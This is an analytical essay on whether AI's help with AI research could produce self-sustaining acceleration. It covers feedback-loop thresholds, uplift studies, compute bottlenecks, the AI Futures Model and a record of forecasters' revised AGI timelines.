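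Nobody has measured how much each additional point of model capability raises engineers' output, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by about four. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required AI to multiply output by about twelve.

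At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is 0.56. A loop that weak can't sustain its own acceleration, but AI would still more than double the long-run effect of each improvement. If people make algorithms 10% more efficient, the feedback eventually adds another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%.

### Changing the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The table repeats it with other rates of algorithmic progress. Only the 15% figure is theirs, and the others are new calculations using their formula.

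| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point if effort grows 3-fold a year | Threshold if effort grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 25% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 21% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 18% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 10% |

If effort triples each year, the threshold is just above the estimated 9% with a sixfold gain in efficiency and below it with a tenfold gain. It crosses 9% at a gain of about sevenfold. Published estimates of the gain fall on both sides of that figure, so the calculation alone can't rule out acceleration.

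But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues count AI agents' computing time as part of it, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. If this use averaged 5% of research spending over those six months (OpenAI hasn't given the figure), its growth, weighted by spending, would raise the growth of total effort from threefold to about 4.5-fold a year. Even a tenfold gain in efficiency would then leave the threshold above 9%, as the last column shows.

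The 9% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview was almost five points further above the company's earlier trend than Opus 4.7 was. That suggests a rise of about 20 points since 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, which would lower the figure to 7% per point.

A larger correction is needed because research effort depends on chips as well as people's output, and making programmers faster doesn't add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. By their rule that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, quadrupling people's output raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6. Over 16 points that is 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The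 figure could be higher if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments, because each chip would then contribute more.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect the rate to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If AI had added nothing during the first eight points and all of the fourfold uplift during the last eight, the current rate would be 17% per point, or about 6% after the correction for salaries, which is slightly below the threshold for tenfold progress. It is therefore more likely than not that the loop had not reached self-sustaining acceleration when they made their estimate, but the margin is small under the most favourable assumptions.

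For newer models, we can calculate what the condition requires, but we can't tell whether a lab has met it. GPT-6 Astra scores four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. To meet the condition at 15% per point, research effort at OpenAI would have to be about 85% higher with Astra than with Sol. The company's agents became much better at its research tasks between March and October, but we can't convert their success rate into a percentage increase in research effort.

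### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much AI should have improved from extra training compute and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure a country's technological progress in a similar way, as the economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. If researchers overestimate the growth in compute, they will underestimate the progress in algorithms.

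The threefold figure covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole training process, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, Cunningham and colleagues found one estimate of 3.5-fold a year from 2025 and another of tenfold from February 2026. Compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain because most labs keep them secret.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. If outsiders' overestimates grew over time, outsiders will have credited algorithms with too little progress,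 but a constant overestimate wouldn't affect the growth rate. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

There is also good evidence that an estimate based only on pretraining misses a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares pretraining *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, with capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, that 22-point gain is equivalent to about thirty times as much compute. Some of the gain came from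 compute that OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning, but hardly any of it would appear in a pretraining estimate.

So threefold is probably too low. But tenfold is hard to reconcile with the 6.5 in the same calculation. With that value, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 correspond to a twelvefold increase in effective compute. The two models were more than a year apart, so a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms would account for essentially the whole increase and leave almost no room for growth in training compute.

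Anthropic's training runs could have barely grown, given what it has disclosed. If they grew more than that, either algorithms improved more slowly than tenfold or capability responds to them less strongly than 6.5, and a weaker response would raise the threshold again. Using tenfold in the formula without changing the 6.5 therefore assumes that training runs barely grew.

### How much AI helps the people who use it

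The best-designed study of AI's effect on programmers is METR's randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

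METR began a second trial later that year, with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so declined to take part or held back the tasks where they most wanted its help.

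Later evidence comes mostly from surveys. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 ECI points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point. The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

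In the first METR trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Working with AI can feel faster because it takes less effort, and people rarely know how long the same task would have taken without it.

A consistent bias matters less when we compare two self-reports. If people overstate AI's help by half in both 2025 and 2026, the ratio between their answers is still correct. But the 9% estimate compares a 2026 self-report with a 2025 baseline of roughly zero speedup, which rests partly on METR's measured result. The developers in that trial *believed* AI had saved them 20% of their time, an uplift of 1.25. With that as the baseline, the increase to four is 3.2-fold, or about 7% per ECI point. The two groups were very different, so this only indicates how much the choice of baseline matters.

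Self-reports also can't show how much of the gain came from more capable models. Between the two dates, people learned to use AI agents and companies built better tools for running them. Attributing the whole gain to higher ECI scores therefore overestimates the effect of each ECI point.

They also don't show how much faster a lab makes progress. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The work was useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on it. The poll's wording was meant to exclude such extra work. Even when work would have been done anyway, a researcher who finishes the code for an experiment in a quarter of the time may wait just as long for the result.

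### What labs record about their own work

Lab records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain over 16 points would be 13% per point, below the original 15%.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative about AI's abilities. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these results as gains in real training speed, because they depend on how much waste the starting code contains.

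METR ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where contestants had already found many improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that an AI agent found cheap gains at first but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors could still find improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's results come from a single run, and the estimate of labour costs comes from interviews. Still, leading labs' code for their largest training runs has probably had more attention from experts than Anthropic's test code, so the speedrun may be a better guide to how much agents can improve that code.

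The ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. In November 2025 the best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a researcher's choice will be a good one, so a lab that let Claude make every such decision would gain at some moments and lose at others.

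Claude has done best where someone else supplied the question and a way to score the answer. In a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

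These results are strong evidence that AI now does useful research, and quite weak evidence about the size of the third elasticity. Outsiders also have trouble checking them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anthropic compiled its index of AI-led work, which stood at 26% in August, from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

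Labs' spending is stronger evidence of feedback than their employees' impressions. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argued that chips were too scarce for labs to give automated researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of them. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards internal coding agents suggests that the company now considers these agents worth a growing share of its chips. But the starting share may have been tiny, and people still direct the research.

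### Whether people and chips can replace each other

At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. An automated reviewer can do some of that work. A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to fix, unless more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other in AI research, using what labs bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two can easily replace each other, labs should have bought far more computing per employee. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, labs used about 2.6% more computing per employee, which is an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. An elasticity above 1 means that a growing number of AI researchers could keep making progress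 on a fixed stock of chips.

But labs might have bought those chips because their models had grown, and larger models need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labs had not replaced experiments with people. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

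The data, 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. A constant error wouldn't matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio changed over time, the second version's estimate could be badly wrong. AI also did little of the research in those years.

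*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that progress could also be limited by a shortage of compute for the final training run. The researchers tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, which they tested on small models, and others from the literature explained less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute, so efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

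Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms a hundred times better changes nothing, because compute is still 100. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability rises to a million. Under this formula, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its algorithms and get no benefit until it bought more chips.

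If algorithms improved by only 1.5-fold a year on a fixed stock of chips, the threshold for acceleration would be about 42% per ECI point, far above any estimate of what AI contributes. But past progress may be a poor guide, because labs expected to have more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that worked best without additional compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI limited to a fixed stock of chips might search for such algorithms.

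Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that they are right, because some of the models Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. But the disclosure doesn't show how many chips Anthropic needed for earlier experiments. A lab could need more and more chips to discover a training method that uses very few, and McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI development.

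### Whether progress has already sped up

If AI were adding a lot to research, progress should be outpacing the growth in staff and chips. Progress has certainly sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

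Those dates are too early for AI's help with research to be the main cause. Anthropic didn't release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025, and METR ran its first trial after that. Epoch AI notes that the faster pace began at about the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method explains the faster pace better than the start of an intelligence explosion does, but a forecaster who saw only the graph might mistake one for the other.

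Pretraining at OpenAI sped up later, when agents were already doing much of the coding. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that the company's models are now below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

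According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and expects that a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. To work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, outsiders would need to know how quickly OpenAI's research spending rose during the same months.

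## What a careful forecast of a take-off needs

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company to reach this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Five days after METR published its estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027.

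How far to believe a forecast like that depends on how the forecasters reached it. A careful forecast of a take-off needs seven things:

1. An event that somebody can judge. A prediction needs an observable event, a date and a probability, but a take-off could begin inside a company that keeps quiet about it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this point about Anthropic's prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. A verdict from public evidence could come late if the company doesn't release its most powerful systems. Anthropic's statements also left it unclear whether the company thought the event more likely than not.
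2. A measure of capability that the forecaster fixes in advance. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the author expected something more like hours or days. A forecaster who could choose between these afterwards could hardly be wrong.
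3. A model of the feedback loop and its bottlenecks. A trend line from the years when people did the research can't show how long AI researchers would have to wait for chips and training runs.
4. Ranges for the parameters and for the form of the equation. Trying a hundred values for an exponent doesn't help if the real exponent changes along the way.
5. A point beyond which the forecaster stops trusting the model. An equation gives a number for 2050 as easily as for next March.
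6. Early signs, with figures attached, that would raise or lower the probability. Otherwise a forecaster can treat almost any news as confirmation.
7. A record of revisions and scores. One common score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast then scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single event can't separate skill from luck, so the record should include many shorter-term questions.

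### A forecast of a thousandfold gain

Suppose AI has just taken over all the research at a lab, and we want to know the chance that the lab's algorithms become a thousand times more efficient within five years. The three labs compared earlier all start by tripling their efficiency each year. With exponents of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, they take 9.1, 6.3 and 4.5 years to reach the thousandfold gain. Only the lab with the exponent of 1.1 meets the deadline, so the probability is the weight we give to 1.1. The forecast therefore has no more evidence behind it than our opinion about the exponent.

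The deadline also matters a lot. If we give the three exponents weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance is 10% within five years, 40% within seven and 100% within ten.

We don't know the starting rate either. To meet the five-year deadline, efficiency must initially grow about 7.3-fold a year if the exponent is 0.9, 4-fold if it is 1.0, or 2.7-fold if it is 1.1. In the last column of the table, we treat starting rates of 2.5-fold, 3-fold and 6-fold a year as equally likely.

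| Weights on 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 | Chance if the starting rate is threefold | Chance if the starting rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 10% | 17% |
| One third each | 33% | 33% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 50% | 43% |

Accounting for this uncertainty brings the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts closer together. A lab that starts at sixfold meets the deadline even with an exponent of 1.0, while a lab that starts at 2.5-fold misses it even with an exponent of 1.1.

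The form of the equation can matter more. A forecast that considers only constant exponents, however wide their range, leaves out the possibility that the exponent changes along the way. If the exponent starts at 1.1 but drops to 0.9 after a tenfold gain, the thousandfold gain takes 6.1 years and misses the deadline. Someone who puts a 50% probability on a starting exponent of 1.1, but thinks there's an even chance of such a drop, should halve the forecast to 25%.

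### How the AI Futures Model works

Among public forecasts, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) probably comes closest to meeting the seven requirements. The AI Futures Project is the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, and Daniel Kokotajlo is its executive director. Its model is a simulation that runs many times with different parameter values, in three stages:

1. *Automating coding.* The simulation extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that the forecaster considers enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The trend bends down if chips and staff grow more slowly, and up as AI speeds up research. The forecaster can also assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.
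2. *Automating research taste.* Taste here means skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding speeds up the work, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits how much. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and who makes human researchers obsolete.
3. *The take-off.* AI does all the research until it becomes superintelligent or runs short of improvements. The Project calls an AI superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

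Whether the last stage speeds up depends mostly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter. The model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so a take-off can continue even when taste alone wouldn't sustain it.

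The Project takes bottlenecks seriously. In August 2026 it corrected its simulation, which had applied each improvement in algorithms without allowing time to train a new model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Adding that time made very fast take-offs less likely, as the earlier argument about generation time would suggest. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that other delays were missing too, so he set a minimum take-off length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

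The definition of the event is harder to defend. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company faces that choice, and if somebody asked managers what they would do, two at the same company might disagree.

Kokotajlo has shown that the form of the equation can shift the forecast by five years or by one, depending on the doubling time. In December 2025 his version of the model, in which horizons grow super-exponentially, gave a date of about 2029 for an Automated Coder. With an ordinary exponential and all his other parameters unchanged, the date was 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

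The Project says it uses the same rule of thumb as Alexander and wouldn't confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. Yet its simulations run past 2050, and Eli Lifland's range for an Automated Coder extended to 2085, by which time he thought it 90% likely to have arrived. A date that late can only mean "perhaps not for a very long time". Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of a take-off than on the date of an Automated Coder, which is sensible because METR's data bear directly only on the date.

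### Where to put the finish line

METR's horizons give the model a measure of progress, but nobody knows what length of task an AI must handle to replace a programming staff. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder about six months earlier. He may have been right to revise his estimate, but changing the threshold as new evidence comes in makes the forecast harder to test.

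By August the Project preferred a different measure, uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest forecast assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

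The starting point is less clear than this end point. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives 44 months, ending in spring 2030. Starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, it gives 13 months, ending in autumn 2027.

The AI Futures Project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is only a modest reason, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The Project disclosed this and acknowledged that its forecasters might have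 been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 was much weaker. That summer a computational physicist worked through its code and published a long critique, mainly of its curves.

One version assumed that AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, that the next doubling would take 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Under those assumptions, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite by then whatever its starting value. Even if it started at 15 billionths of a second, it would reach 15 minutes after 44 months and become infinite a month later.

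The forecasters had put ranges on many of their parameters but not on the starting horizon or the 10%, though the 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

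Another test was to run the model backwards. Its equation for AI's contribution to research implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had written that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Every forecaster should run this test, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't require waiting to see what happens.

The forecasters accepted several of these criticisms. They apologised for sharing a graph that didn't closely represent the model's typical results, and dropped one of their arguments for an accelerating curve. Lifland's next version put a range on the 10%. The forecasters defended their guess at the highest score AI could reach on a benchmark, saying that guessing was better than not fitting a curve at all. They also still preferred a super-exponential, because they believed AI will eventually outperform people on tasks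 of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. But they had pointed out a problem with this argument in their write-up of the 2025 model. METR counts the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it beats a person, so if long tasks always remain somewhat harder than short ones, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms everybody. The physicist noted that the forecasters hadn't been willing to endorse the argument for an infinite horizon, and didn't accept it either.

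METR's data can't settle whether the curve is super-exponential, but the question is less urgent than it looks. The December model lets forecasters assume either answer, and most of the change in the Project's dates had other causes.

With median parameters, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder) moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the December model. About two of the five extra years came from reducing AI's contribution to research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving algorithms and contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year.

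Mistakes in the model moved the date more than news about AI did. Putting ranges on the parameters can't account for that kind of error. When the old model gave December 2028, Lifland used his judgement and set his own median at 2030, because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found.

### A record of changed minds

Few forecasters publish their past predictions of when AGI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, and the table gives a selection. Each entry is the date by which the forecaster thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the two announced in April 2026.

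| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his median five times, always to an earlier date. A forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should already have made it, so a run like this suggests he was reacting too slowly. Since then, his median has moved both earlier and later.

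Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. Some compared the most likely year in his old forecast with the median of a new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

The two men use the same model but still disagree. The AI Futures Project attributes much of their disagreement about the Automated Coder to intuition about where recent progress in coding agents is heading. Their views of the take-off differ mainly in how quickly they expect AI's research taste to improve.

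The Project also checks its scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. This is more accountability than most forecasters offer. But measuring the pace only shows whether the scenario is behind schedule. It doesn't test whether events that the forecasters called 30% likely happen 30% of the time.

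### The November revision

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is roughly 2 raised to the power 0.8, and that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's range, and a factor of 1.2 would be a much weaker reason to move a forecast earlier.

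The middle figure is plausible because it is close to the 1.6-fold rise in research effort calculated earlier from a fourfold uplift and the share of costs spent on salaries. But a faster pace doesn't show that the loop sustains its own acceleration.

METR also measured progress with well-specified tests. Naam finds that, on OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". This forecast seems easier to defend than one above 50%, because the revision depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range and redacted evidence.

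The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August, the Project's forecasters hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for one. Stating the condition is an improvement, but if governments or companies do slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecast. AI may eventually help with conditional questions like this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional ones, and nobody has yet shown they have caught up.

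### Forecasts of different events

In 2025 METR ran a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so a threefold acceleration would mean three years' growth in one, or about a thousandfold a year.

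In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. By this he meant an AI that could plausibly build its own successor. His evidence was a collection of benchmarks. On one, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI did less well at improving small language models through further training, scoring 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts.

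Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks most AI research doesn't need them. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, and fix it. This supports his forecast that AI could build a successor, but it is weaker evidence that successors would arrive faster and faster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful. The table lists their forecasts with the others.

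| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert in METR's pilot | Effective compute grows three times as fast | By 2029 | 20% |
| Median superforecaster in METR's pilot | The same | By 2029 | 8% |
| Clark | An AI could build its own successor | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Lifland and colleagues | A Superhuman AI Researcher, barring a deliberate slowdown | In 2027 | "Likely" |
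| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | None given |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are compatible because they are forecasts of different events. One person could hold both by thinking that an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 would have about a one in three chance of leading to an intelligence explosion past human experts by Erdil's deadline. Clark's event could also happen without the acceleration in METR's pilot, if AI did all the research but the supply of chips still limited progress. And growth in effective compute could triple because of a large increase in investment, with people still in charge of the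 research.

Forecasters can agree about every benchmark and still give different dates for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that some people expect it late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. The author considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil has written for. Measuring how much AI speeds up real research might resolve that disagreement, but more benchmark results won't.

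### Figures that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could feasibly share. Disclosing the training compute for models since 2024 would narrow estimates of algorithmic progress. Companies could also say how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI researchers. No public figures exist for that last share.

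It would be especially useful to know what share of its research spending a lab devotes to running AI researchers, because Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate the third elasticity from it. If the lab divides its spending efficiently, the elasticity equals that share multiplied by a number that measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes one extra ECI point worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more copies of the same model. Even at 0.3, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15. The estimate is rough, but a published share of 5% or 60% would still be very informative.

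To find out whether chips are the bottleneck, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If they expected little from extra researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, a shortage of chips would soon limit what a large supply of AI researchers could do.

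Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model increases research. A lab could give half its teams the newest model and half the previous one. If the models were four ECI points apart, teams with the newest model would do about 40% more research at the estimated benefit of 9% per point, and about 85% more at the threshold of 0.15 in logarithms, or about 17% per point. A reasonably large trial could distinguish between these results, though it would also have to count the time teams spent waiting for experiments.

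Ord wants labs to report generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter. The useful interval runs from the day one model starts helping with research to the day its successor does, not from one release date to the next. If successive generations took 60, 40 and 27 days, the interval would be shrinking by about a third each time, whereas 60, 40 and 36 days would probably mean the lab was close to the shortest interval it could reach.

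Anthropic's McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker one for withholding a list of dates or the share of a budget, since a competitor would learn very little from those about how to build a better model.
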